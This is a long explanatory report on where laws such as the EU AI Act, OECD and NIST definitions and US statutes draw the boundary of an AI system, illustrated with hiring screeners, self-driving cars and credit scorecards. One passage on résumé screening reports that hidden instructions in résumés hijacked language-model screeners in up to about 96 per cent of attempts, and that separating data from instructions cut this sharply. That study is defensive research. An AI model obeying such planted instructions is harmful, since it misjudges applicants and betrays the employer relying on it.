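# Where legal definitions draw the boundary of an AI system

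## The parts of an AI product and what a legal definition decides

An AI product usually combines a trained model, ordinary software around it, stored data, settings that the customer can change, and often a person who approves the result. A law on artificial intelligence therefore has several candidates for its legal object, the thing to which it attaches its duties. Legislators and policymakers have chosen different ones. The EU AI Act attaches some duties to models and others to systems, several US states regulate decisions about people, and US defence policy regulates weapon systems.

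AI systems have been defined more often than AI models. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. Counting repeats, they found 83 definitions of an AI system or a close variant and 43 of an AI model. They argue that an unclear line between the two places duties on the wrong firm, duplicates compliance work and leaves gaps in enforcement.

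### Models and what surrounds them

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. It consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how the weights combine with the input. The developer sets the weights through training, which means repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on narrower material, as when a recruitment firm trains a general language model on past job applications. The weights usually stay fixed once the product is in use.

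A model needs other software to feed it inputs and use its outputs. An AI system consists of one or more models, that software, the interface and the settings. For a language model, the settings normally include a system prompt, a standing instruction that the product's developer places ahead of each request ("assess applicants only against the listed requirements"). A filter checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks or alters some of them. Some filters are lists of banned words and others are small trained models. A retrieval database holds documents that the software searches during use, adding relevant passages to the model's input, so a new document can change the answers without changing the model's weights. An agent is a system in which a model plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools such as email or a payment service, without a person approving each step.

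The number of components a person sees in a product depends on their access to it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service. An outside auditor sees one component, while someone with internal access sees a model, filters that process its results, queues for human review and layers of customisation.

### Two chains

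The first example is a job-application screener. An employer collects applications through a web form. Data-preparation software extracts the text and sorts it into fields such as education and previous jobs. A model compares the fields with the job description and returns a score, say from 0 to 100. A cut-off rule, perhaps a single line of ordinary code, drops everyone below 70. A human reviewer looks at the remaining applicants or, in some firms, approves the rejections in bulk. Then the rejections go out. The model performs one of these six steps, and the model's developer, the screener's vendor and the employer may each control different steps.

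The parts around the model can change the result substantially. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) ran 210 résumés for 14 job roles through four language models and asked for the judgment in six forms. Numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than a plain pass or fail did. When a model had to choose between two résumés, their order affected its choice. Some résumés contained hidden instructions to the screener, which succeeded in up to about 96 per cent of attempts. Marking off the résumé text from the real instructions and stating who was allowed to change the rules could bring that below 6 per cent, though the effect varied between models. Because none of these changes involved retraining, Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of the configured system. This was a controlled experiment, not a live hiring round, but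 it shows that testing the model alone can miss a large part of how a screener behaves.

The other chain belongs to a machine that acts, such as a self-driving car. Sensors such as cameras and radar measure the road. Object detection, normally done by a trained model, labels parts of the image as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a lorry. Data fusion combines those labels with the radar's distances into one estimate of what is where and how fast it is moving. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and actuators (the brakes, the steering, the motor) carry out the plan. The output can take effect without a person having to review it. At 50 km/h a car covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so small delays in detection, fusion and planning add up to a longer stopping distance, even if each delay is tolerable on its own.

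### Where laws draw the line

Legislators have drawn the boundary at four places on chains like these.

| Legal object | In the job-application screener | In the self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The scoring model | The object-detection model, and the planner if it is a trained one |
| Assembled system | The model with the data preparation, cut-off rule and reviewer's screen that the vendor supplies | Detection, fusion and planning software together |
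| Decision | The rejection, and whatever technology made or shaped it | No close match: braking does not decide anyone's access to work or credit |
| Whole chain | Everything from the application form to the rejection, people included | Everything from the sensor to the brakes |

Laws about decisions and laws about models can each cover things the other leaves out. A law about decisions applies based on the outcome, so it can cover a crude scoring formula that a law about models would exclude, but it may not cover a powerful model that makes no decisions about people.

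"System" also has different meanings. Sun and colleagues use it for the models, the interface and the configuration that connects them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use "AI system" for the whole deployed arrangement, including procurement practices and staff incentives. The EU AI Act is much closer to the narrower use. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's published text, defines an AI system as "machine-based", which suggests that the human reviewer is not part of the system, even where the Act requires human oversight of it.

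### What follows from the choice

The boundary determines whether the law applies at all. The EU AI Act does not define an agent, but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, compared the properties of agents with the Act's definition of an AI system and concluded that an agent meets every element of it. A firm therefore cannot avoid the Act by calling its product an agent. Uses are harder to classify than products. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. That tool falls within the Act's high-risk category, which carries the heaviest duties for permitted systems. In another company, personnel staff rank applicants by hand but ask the same assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is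 also high-risk.

The choice of what to regulate also determines who has legal duties. Under Article 3, a provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system professionally. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another firm's general-purpose model creates two legal objects, the model and the system. If the agent ranks CVs, books interviews and drafts rejection emails, the model's developer is responsible for the model, the firm that built the agent is responsible for a high-risk system, and the employer has a deployer's duties. If the Act regulated only models, the firm that built the agent and the employer would have no duties under it.

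A legal definition also decides what someone must test or document. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated employment decision tools, but does not extend that audit to the hiring process around the tool. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a whole process, covering seven stages at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. The data held about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. The overall outcome looked even, as women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired. In mid-salary jobs, however, the agency shortlisted 7.43 per cent of women and 9.45 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.786. In full-time jobs the ratio was 0.758. US practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

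Galdón-Clavell says an audit of the tool alone would miss this. But some of the disparity came to light because the audit split the figures by salary and contract type, which an auditor of a single tool could also do. The stronger evidence for a wide boundary is that analysts turned each employer's wishes into search keywords without keeping a record of them, and that the agency had no access to the platform's matching logic. The data did not show how much the platform and the analysts each contributed to the gaps, and they contained no information on candidates' qualifications, so the gaps do not prove discrimination by anyone in particular.

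Finally, a definition fixes which later changes bring fresh duties. The EU AI Act speaks of a "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already on the market or in use that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. Schnurr tries this out on a screener that a retailer has bought for entry-level jobs. Using it for internal promotions as well, with attendance records and a new video-analysis feature, probably counts. Other changes are less clear:

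- The personnel department retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

The lowered cut-off is the difficult case because it may change the risk to applicants without any change to the code or training data. Much depends on what the provider wrote in the first assessment, so providers have a reason to think strategically about how broadly to write it. Employers have some time to prepare because, as Galdón-Clavell notes, EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties for employment systems to 2 December 2027.

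### Two kinds of gap

A coverage gap occurs when the part of a product that causes a harm lies outside what the law covers. Suppose a law requires only bias testing of the scoring model. An employer tidies its files with a data-preparation script that deletes every job shorter than six months. The model then receives almost no work history for nurses who work on short agency contracts. It scores the records it receives correctly, and it passes every test on complete résumés. A law that covered the assembled system would include the script if the vendor had supplied it. If the employer wrote the script, coverage would depend on whether the law counts a customer's additions as part of the system.

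A harm can also escape regulation even when every part falls under some law, because no one is legally responsible for how the parts work together. This is a combination gap. For example, suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and the model scores them as follows.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 people | 10 people |
| 60 | 40 people | 80 people |
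| 40 | 30 people | 10 people |
| Average score | 60 | 60 |

One law requires the vendor to test the model for bias. The vendor finds that the two groups have equal average scores and reports no bias. Another law requires the employer to disclose its cut-off, and the employer discloses that it is 70 for everybody. A third requires human review, and the reviewer invites half of the applicants who met the cut-off in each group, so fifteen people from group A and five from group B get interviews. The vendor did not know the cut-off, and the employer never saw how the scores were distributed. Discrimination law may still apply to the outcome afterwards, but none of the three AI duties required anyone to test how the cut-off would affect each group before the rejections went out.

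The theory behind such cases is older than the current laws. Bower, Kitchen and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, modelled hiring as at least two stages, choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire, and showed that fair stages may not add up to a fair process. For example, if one group advances at 0.85 times the rate of another at each of two stages, its overall rate is about 0.72 times the other's, below the 0.8 mark that each stage cleared. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, found that two stages are enough to produce any degree of unfairness, because people drop out along the way and later judgments can depend on who is left. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for safety, that two agents can be unable to reach a forbidden goal separately but able to reach it by combining their capabilities. These proofs establish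 that such failures are possible but don't measure how often they happen in practice.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 incidents in working AI products into 23 types of failure according to where components meet, though a catalogue of failures does not measure how common they are. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing told regulators a subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence for its use in the 737 MAX-8. In the new aircraft, the subsystem had important differences that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Schnurr gives a hypothetical example that is closer to AI law. One hospital system rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second, from another vendor, uses that rating to decide how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. This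 slightly changes what its ratings mean, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Each system passed its own assessment, and the update may not count as a substantial modification of either.

Always treating the whole supply chain as the legal object would close coverage gaps, but someone must still be legally responsible. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no single firm can see the whole chain. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while the firms that use a product know its setting but may never hear of those weaknesses. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that an update to a base model can introduce new errors into a finished product without the deploying firm's knowledge. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews in which engineers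 habitually took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled.

Reed and colleagues would hold the regulated user of the AI mainly responsible and give firms further up the chain a share of the responsibility that reflects their knowledge and control. Sun and colleagues are fairly flexible about exactly where the line between model and system runs, as long as an identifiable party bears each obligation. For the two groups of applicants, that would mean requiring either the vendor or the employer to test the scores and the cut-off together, and the other to hand over the figures.

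## The OECD definition and how NIST and US statutes use it

The phrase "machine-based system" in the EU AI Act comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. The OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2019, is not legally binding, but legislators and standards bodies have borrowed its definition of an AI system since then. The OECD has revised the definition once and its account of a system's parts twice. These revisions have moved the boundary of an AI system.

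Credit scoring, an example the OECD uses, shows how the boundary has moved. Suppose a program takes a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a score. A bank clerk reads the score and grants or refuses the loan. The OECD's texts differ on whether the clerk is part of the AI system.

### 2019: sensors, operational logic and actuators

An OECD expert group agreed on the first OECD description of an AI system in February 2019. It drew on *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that describes an AI agent as perceiving its surroundings and acting on them. In the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, an AI system has three elements. Sensors collect raw data from the environment. Operational logic turns the data into predictions, recommendations or decisions that serve a given set of objectives. Actuators use those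 outputs to change the environment. Sensors and actuators can be "either machines or humans", and a person may also derive a result from the model.

On this account, the clerk is an actuator because the clerk's approval gets the applicant a loan. Sun and colleagues point out that a program that only produces a score has no actuator, so strictly it is not an AI system, while the program and the clerk together are a hybrid of human and machine. Few people would describe a bank's software that way. In another of the OECD's examples, an app describes obstacles aloud to a visually impaired pedestrian, who then decides how to move. Even more oddly, the same reasoning makes the pedestrian part of the AI system.

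The OECD's formal definition was shorter and did not mention the three elements. It covered a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing an environment, for objectives people have defined. When the OECD applied its account to credit scoring, it treated borrowers' data and a set of rules as the inputs, the score as the recommendation, and the granting of loans as the environment the score influences. The example does not mention the clerk. The 2019 material therefore supports both answers.

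The OECD's three-element account also leaves out the computer. Sun and colleagues observe that, under this account, a self-driving car consists of its radar, its engine and a logical mapping between them. Russell and Norvig had counted the computing device as part of the agent. If an overheating processor delayed the brakes, a law that copied the OECD's three elements would not clearly cover the processor.

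### 2022: the model replaces the operational logic

The OECD (2022) published a framework to help governments classify AI systems along five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. In it, the OECD defined an AI model separately for the first time, as an "actionable representation" of all or part of a system's surroundings. In the bank's case, the model would be a description of how borrowers with different histories tend to repay. In the framework's diagram, however, the model replaces the operational logic, so it also produces the recommendation.

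To simplify the diagram, the OECD merged data collection with the data itself, and the system's outcomes with the actions that follow. Sun and colleagues object that inputs now appear to flow straight from the world into the model, which may leave data preparation outside the system. Suppose the bank's script for counting missed payments wrongly counts a payment that is one day late as missed. It is hard to tell from the 2022 diagram whether the script is part of the system.

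The objection is stronger against the diagram than against the rest of the framework. Elsewhere, the OECD describes most working AI systems as composites and gives the example of Google Photos, where searching for a date uses an ordinary lookup and searching for "flowers" uses a model.

The OECD framework lists bank employees as users of a credit-scoring system, and consumers and the bank among those the system affects. This places the clerk more clearly outside the system, as someone who works with it. The framework still covers how autonomously the system acts and what role people play, and the OECD rates credit scoring as "low autonomy".

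Members of the public who tried the framework found it difficult to agree on how much the human does. In a 2021 consultation, a small group of 26 volunteers classified the credit-scoring system, one of the OECD's simplest examples. More than 65 per cent of them agreed on how expert its users were, but no answer about the system's level of autonomy or the degree of human involvement received more than about half of the responses.

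### 2023 and 2024: the revised definition

OECD member countries approved a new definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum the following March. Under the new definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs include content, so the definition covers programs that write text or make images. The system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit", whereas the old definition required people to have defined them. It is enough that the outputs "can influence" a physical or virtual environment.

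Those last two words largely settle whether the clerk is part of the system. A score can influence a loan decision as soon as the program produces it, so the system is complete whether the clerk follows the score, overrides it or never opens the file. How much the clerk does affects the system's autonomy. A program whose scores a clerk reviews is less autonomous than one that sends out refusals by itself, but both are AI systems. This reading is more workable than treating the clerk as an actuator, but it leaves the clerk's own habits, such as refusing everyone just below a round number, outside the definition.

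The word "infers" has been harder to interpret. *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators by Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), contains two opposite readings of it. Margaret Mitchell, writing on the OECD definition, argues that programs built from hand-written rules do not infer anything and so fall outside the definition, although people have called such programs AI for decades. Rumman Chowdhury, writing on the nearly identical definition in Colorado's 2024 AI Act, counts rule-based programs as covered. The OECD agrees with Chowdhury on this point, since it lists "knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques that AI normally includes. But a court with only the definition to work from could reasonably adopt either reading, and the EU has had to base a legal test on the same word.

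Mitchell also thinks the definition is too broad. A traditional weather forecast uses sensor data and the equations of physics to produce predictions, and people act on them by wearing coats or delaying planting. It appears to meet every element of the definition, yet few people would call it AI. She also objects that the revised definition no longer mentions that people set a system's objectives and produce its training data. If the bank's program learned from twenty years of biased lending decisions, for example, nothing in the definition would lead a regulator to examine them.

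### One source, several meanings of "model"

Definitions of an AI system are similar across countries mostly because of copying. Sun and colleagues traced this by comparing wording and following citations in government and standards documents published up to October 2025 and in the 37 academic studies that passed their screening. The 83 definitions they counted are far from independent, because most of the official ones derive from the OECD's 2019 work, which in turn drew on Russell and Norvig.

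The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states that it adapted its definition from the OECD's and from ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard for AI vocabulary. That standard cites the OECD's work on the life cycle of AI systems. The evidence that the OECD influenced the EU AI Act is less direct. The Act's articles do not cite the OECD, so the evidence comes from shared wording and supporting documents. The draft Act also influenced the OECD, which took it into account when revising its own definition.

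Copying spreads a text's weaknesses along with its wording. In the 2024 memorandum, Sun and colleagues found five senses of "model", which look like this in a bank:

- a component that draws inferences from inputs, such as the scoring module in the bank's software;
- a representation of something, here a statistical picture of how borrowers repay (this sense comes from ISO/IEC 22989);
- any function from inputs to outputs, such as the formula that turns an applicant's details into a score;
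- a world model, which predicts what would follow from each available action, such as the likely loss at each credit limit;
- a policy, which chooses the action, for instance by setting the credit limit itself.

The first three can describe the same object, and a policy is one kind of input-output function. The serious conflict is between the last two. Suppose one bank uses a model to predict losses, and a separate line of code picks the highest credit limit with an acceptable loss. Another bank trains a single model to pick the limit directly. A duty to "test the model" would cover the choice of limit at the second bank and might miss it at the first, although customers of both banks get their limits from software. According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD widened the term "model" because some modern systems learn which action to take without building a picture of their environment, so they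 had no model under the older meaning.

The OECD acknowledges in its memorandum that people interpret "model" differently, and says the definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility for AI systems", leaving those questions to each jurisdiction. That is a fair defence of a non-binding recommendation meant to let governments talk about roughly the same thing, and Sun and colleagues accept as much. They object when a legislature borrows the vocabulary and then attaches one set of duties to models and another to systems.

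### The US statute and the NIST framework, clause by clause

Congress and NIST each adapted the 2019 definition before the OECD revised it. Congress's version is in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 and is now in the U.S. Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). NIST's version is in its *AI Risk Management Framework* of January 2023, a guide for organisations that build or use AI.

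| Clause | OECD, 2019 | Federal statute, 2021 | NIST framework, 2023 | OECD, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "engineered or machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "a given set of objectives" | "explicit or implicit" |
| How it works | Only in the accompanying account | Perceives environments, abstracts them into models "in an automated manner", uses "model inference" to formulate options | No clause | "infers" from its input how to generate outputs |
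| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same three | "outputs such as" the same three | "outputs such as" the same three, and content |
| Effect | Influences real or virtual environments | The same | The same | "can influence" physical or virtual environments |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | No clause | Varying levels | Varying levels, and varying adaptiveness after deployment |

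The largest difference is in the third row. Suppose a credit analyst writes a scorecard by hand, with ten points for each year in a job and minus fifty for each missed payment. The OECD's 2019 account allowed for this because it included abstracting perceptions into models either "in an automated manner" or "manually". Congress kept "in an automated manner" but dropped "or manually". If all three steps in the U.S. Code are conditions, a program that applies the analyst's scorecard is not artificial intelligence under federal law. One could also read them as a description of how AI usually works, because they follow a sentence beginning with "means" that is complete without them. NIST's definition has no such clause, so the scorecard fits it more easily.

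The statute's list of outputs is also closed. If a language model summarizes an applicant's file, the summary is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Nathan Walker, in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, argues that the statute still applies because these models generate text by making predictions, but wants Congress to add the word "generate" to remove the doubt. NIST's definition avoids most of the problem by introducing its list with "such as". Walker also worries that "human-defined objectives" could exclude agents that set their own goals. This gap seems smaller, because an agent told by a bank to reduce bad loans is pursuing an objective that people defined, even if it works out the steps itself.

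The statute's last step is to formulate "options for information or action". The clerk chooses among those options after that step, and so is outside the system. A clerk who types in the applicant's details supplies what the statute calls "human-based inputs", but supplying an input does not make someone part of a machine. NIST's wording is slightly more open to including the clerk. NIST took "engineered" from ISO/IEC 22989, and Christine Custis suggests in the same handbook that an engineered system might include people as well as machines. A lending procedure that a bank has designed around both a program and a clerk could then count as one system, though NIST did not say this explicitly.

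The statute imposes no duties on the bank. Its definition applies "in this chapter", which sets up federal research programmes and committees. It applies elsewhere only when another text refers to it, as six executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump did between 2023 and 2025. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the statute's definition of AI and added a broader one for "AI system", which covered any software, hardware, tool or other utility that operates "in whole or in part using AI". Under that wording, a lender's entire loan-processing application would qualify because one module calculates a score. Trump revoked the order in 2025.

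Other federal texts use a different definition, which Congress wrote for the Department of Defense in 2018. It gives five alternative descriptions of AI, one of which covers "a set of techniques, including machine learning" and so does not require a system. The White House budget office used this older definition in its April 2025 memorandum on how federal agencies should use AI, which Walker considers a mistake. As a result, a federal agency that scores loan applications has to check one definition for the memorandum and another for an executive order that cites the 2020 Act.

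### Why NIST can take in so much

NIST's definition is about as short as the OECD's, but the framework built on it covers much more. NIST organised the framework around the OECD's 2022 dimensions and a system's life cycle, from planning and data collection to testing, deployment and monitoring. NIST treats AI risks as partly social, so they depend on the software and also on who operates it and in what setting. A bank that follows the framework would look at the lending records behind the score, the script that counts missed payments, how far clerks rely on the result, and whether a rejected applicant can challenge it.

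NIST's framework can cover this much because it is voluntary. A law with the same scope would have to specify who is responsible for each part, but overlapping responsibilities do little harm in a voluntary framework. The vendor and the bank can both examine the cut-off score, using whatever information each has, and neither has to prove that the job was the other's.

But both can also decide not to examine it. NIST cannot fine either of them, and an applicant who loses a loan because of the faulty script has no legal claim under the framework. Lending and discrimination laws may provide one, but they have their own boundaries. A firm can also adopt only part of the framework, for example by documenting its model thoroughly but never checking how its clerks use the scores.

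NIST's more recent projects are narrower and more technical. In August 2025 it proposed security "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of computer-security controls to particular uses of AI, with separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on securing agents, and the next month it launched an initiative on agent standards. The January request described an agent system as at least one generative model plus the scaffolding software that gives it tools. This description explicitly includes the software around the model, but the clerk and the applicant, who matter so much in the risk framework, are largely absent. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for a revision of the framework to remove references to misinformation,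 diversity and climate change. Those edits would change which risks the framework mentions but not its definition of an AI system.

### When a voluntary text becomes binding

A legislature can give the framework legal force by rewarding firms that follow it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act did so before the state replaced it. As Chowdhury explains in the handbook, the Act offered a safe harbour from liability to organisations that followed a recognised standard such as NIST's. Similarly, under the Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's companion guide on generative AI or another recognised framework.

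A contract can have the same effect between two companies. If the bank's agreement with its software vendor requires the vendor to "manage risks in accordance with the NIST framework", and the vendor never tests the script that counts missed payments, the bank may be able to sue for breach. The rejected applicant usually cannot, because they are not a party to the contract.

In both situations, a judge would have to answer the question that NIST could leave open. The judge would have to decide whether a vendor complied with the framework if it thoroughly tested the scoring model but not the script or the clerks' use of the scores. The framework recommends attention to all three but does not assign any of them to the vendor. The parties can avoid much of that argument by listing the components in the contract and naming who tests each one.

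## The EU test that separates AI systems from other software

The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act is nearly identical to the OECD's 2023 definition, but the Act's version has legal consequences. Software that does not meet it is not subject to the Act's rules on AI systems, whatever harm the software does. For systems covered by the definition, the maximum fines are 7 per cent of a firm's annual worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice and 3 per cent for breaching the high-risk or transparency rules, according to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025).

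The Act also required the European Commission to explain the definition. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and adopted the final text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 3(1) means.

### The seven elements

The Commission divides the definition into seven elements.

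| Element | Wording in Article 3(1) | Must a system have it? | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | "a machine-based system" | Yes | No software |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Yes, to some degree | Tools that a person works entirely by hand |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | No | Nothing |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes | Almost nothing |
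| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Yes | Most of the software that the Act leaves out |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Yes, but the list is open | Very little |
| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Yes, but a possible effect is enough | Very little |

Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning while in use. The definition says only that a system "may" be adaptive, so a bank can train a credit model once, never update it, and still have an AI system. The Commission also distinguishes a building phase from a use phase and accepts that a required element may appear in only one of them.

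Autonomy is necessary, but the threshold is low. The Commission excludes only systems designed to run with "full manual human involvement and intervention". A program whose scores a clerk reviews still meets this requirement, as it does under the OECD's definition. A system's objective can be implicit, meaning that an observer could deduce it from the system's behaviour or training data.

These elements exclude little software. A payroll program, for example, runs on a computer, calculates each employee's tax without anyone specifying the figure, has an obvious objective, and changes how much money reaches people's accounts. Few people would call it AI, yet inference seems to be the only required element it clearly lacks.

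### What it means to infer

The Act explains inference in Recital 12, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but, unlike the articles, does not bind them. The recital describes inference both as the process of obtaining outputs and as a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The first sense would cover nearly all software, since a payroll program also obtains outputs from inputs.

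The Commission relies mainly on the capability to derive a model, which it connects with the building phase. It reads "infers how to generate outputs" as a reference to that phase. A program is normally an AI system if a training procedure produced its rule from examples, but normally not if a programmer wrote the rule, because Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

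Recital 12 lists two families of techniques that count as inference, the larger of which is machine learning. The Commission's examples of machine learning include a spam filter trained on emails people had labelled, a program that groups chemical compounds without labels, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text, and a robot arm that learned to grasp objects by trial and error.

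The other family is "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which experts write down facts and rules and the software reasons from them. The Commission's main example is early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Such a system may contain no trained model, so the EU has not adopted Margaret Mitchell's reading that hand-written rules never infer. Article 10 of the Act supports the Commission. As amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it contains a rule for high-risk AI systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". That rule would have no purpose if only trained software could be AI.

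Expert systems are hard to tell from ordinary rule-based software, however. The Commission's description of logic-based AI includes operations such as "sorting, searching, matching, chaining". A few pages later, it excludes database software that sorts and filters records. It counts early medical expert systems as AI, but elsewhere refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

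One workable test would be whether the software reaches conclusions that nobody wrote down. The Commission does not adopt this test, although it fits most of the Commission's examples. Suppose doctors enter one rule that a fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis, and another that suspected meningitis calls for a hospital referral. The software can combine the two and refer a patient with a fever and a stiff neck, although no doctor wrote that instruction. A payroll program, by contrast, only carries out its steps in the order the programmer gave them.

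### The four groups left out

The Commission accepts that some software systems can infer "in a narrow manner" and still fall outside the definition because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". It describes four groups of such systems.

**Aids to mathematical optimisation** make an established calculation faster or more efficient. For example, a weather service can use machine learning to approximate how clouds form and feed the result into a conventional physics model, or software can predict network traffic so that a satellite can allocate its bandwidth. This exclusion partly answers Mitchell's objection that the OECD's wording covers traditional weather forecasts. A forecasting model that learned directly from past weather would be much harder to exclude.

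**Basic data processing** follows fixed instructions without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. The Commission gives the example of a database query for everyone who bought a product last month. The Commission also excludes software that only describes data or tests a statistical hypothesis, such as a dashboard that shows sales by region but does not recommend which products to promote.

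**Classical heuristics** are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves, assumes the opponent will reply with the best one, and rates the resulting positions with a formula. This exclusion is surprising because looking ahead through moves is a form of search, and the Commission includes "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based AI techniques.

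**Simple prediction** covers systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The Commission bases this exclusion on how well a system performs, not how it was built. Read literally, the exclusion would cover even a large neural network if it predicted no better than an average. But the Commission's examples are all trivial estimates that analysts use as a baseline, so a court would probably limit the exclusion to those.

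### One scorecard built three ways

Credit scoring is a good test because the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons", as DLA Piper (2026) quotes it. Under the Commission's draft guidance, these systems are high-risk whatever other functions they have, according to Mondaq's *High-risk AI in financial services*. But Annex III applies only to AI systems, so it doesn't cover a scorecard that falls outside the definition in Article 3(1), even if the scorecard is used to assess credit.

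Suppose one bank uses the analyst's hand-written scorecard, which the US statute may leave out, and refuses anyone who scores below zero:

score = 10 × years − 50 × missed payments

A second bank uses logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of one of two outcomes. The bank supplies records of past borrowers, each marked as repaid or not repaid. Software then finds the weights that best fit those records. Suppose it arrives at:

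z = 1 + 0.2 × years − 1 × missed payments

Here z is the logarithm of the odds of repayment, and the probability of repayment is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). The bank refuses applicants whose z is below 1, meaning their probability of repayment is below about 73 per cent.

The two banks make the same decisions. The analyst's score is z multiplied by 50, minus 50. An applicant with six years in a job and one missed payment scores 10 at the first bank and has a 77 per cent probability at the second, so both approve. With four years in the job, the same applicant scores −10 and has a 69 per cent probability, so both refuse.

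A third bank trains boosted decision trees on the same kind of records. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment, and raises or lowers the score slightly. Training builds the trees one after another, with each new tree reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. With hundreds of trees, the model can learn that a missed payment matters less after ten years in the same job, which neither formula above can express.

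| Scorecard | What set the weights | Closest exclusion | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written points | An analyst | Basic data processing | Outside |
| Logistic regression | A fitting procedure run on past loans | Aids to optimisation | Unclear, but more likely inside |
| Boosted trees | A training procedure run on past loans | None fits well | Inside |

The boosted trees are the easiest to classify. They learn from labelled examples, like the spam filter in the Commission's example, and find patterns that nobody specified. If they turn out no more accurate than a basic formula, the bank could argue that they fall under the exclusion for simple prediction, but that would stretch the exclusion, because its examples are averages.

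The hand-written points are probably outside the definition because a person chose every number and the program only adds them up. The Commission does not say whether this changes if the analyst used data to choose the numbers. She might pick 50 after reading a table of past defaults, or run a regression and round its weights to convenient numbers. If she ran the regression, it is doubtful that a natural person "solely" defined the rule. The finished program would be the same whether she guessed, read the table or ran the regression, so an inspector could not settle the question by reading the code.

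The guidelines give no clear answer for the second bank's logistic regression. The Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It adds that long, settled use can indicate that a method does not go beyond basic data processing. Lenders have used logistic regression for decades, so the bank can reasonably argue that its scorecard falls outside the definition. Law firms have interpreted the quoted exclusion differently, and its grammar could cover either regression itself or only tools that make regression run faster.

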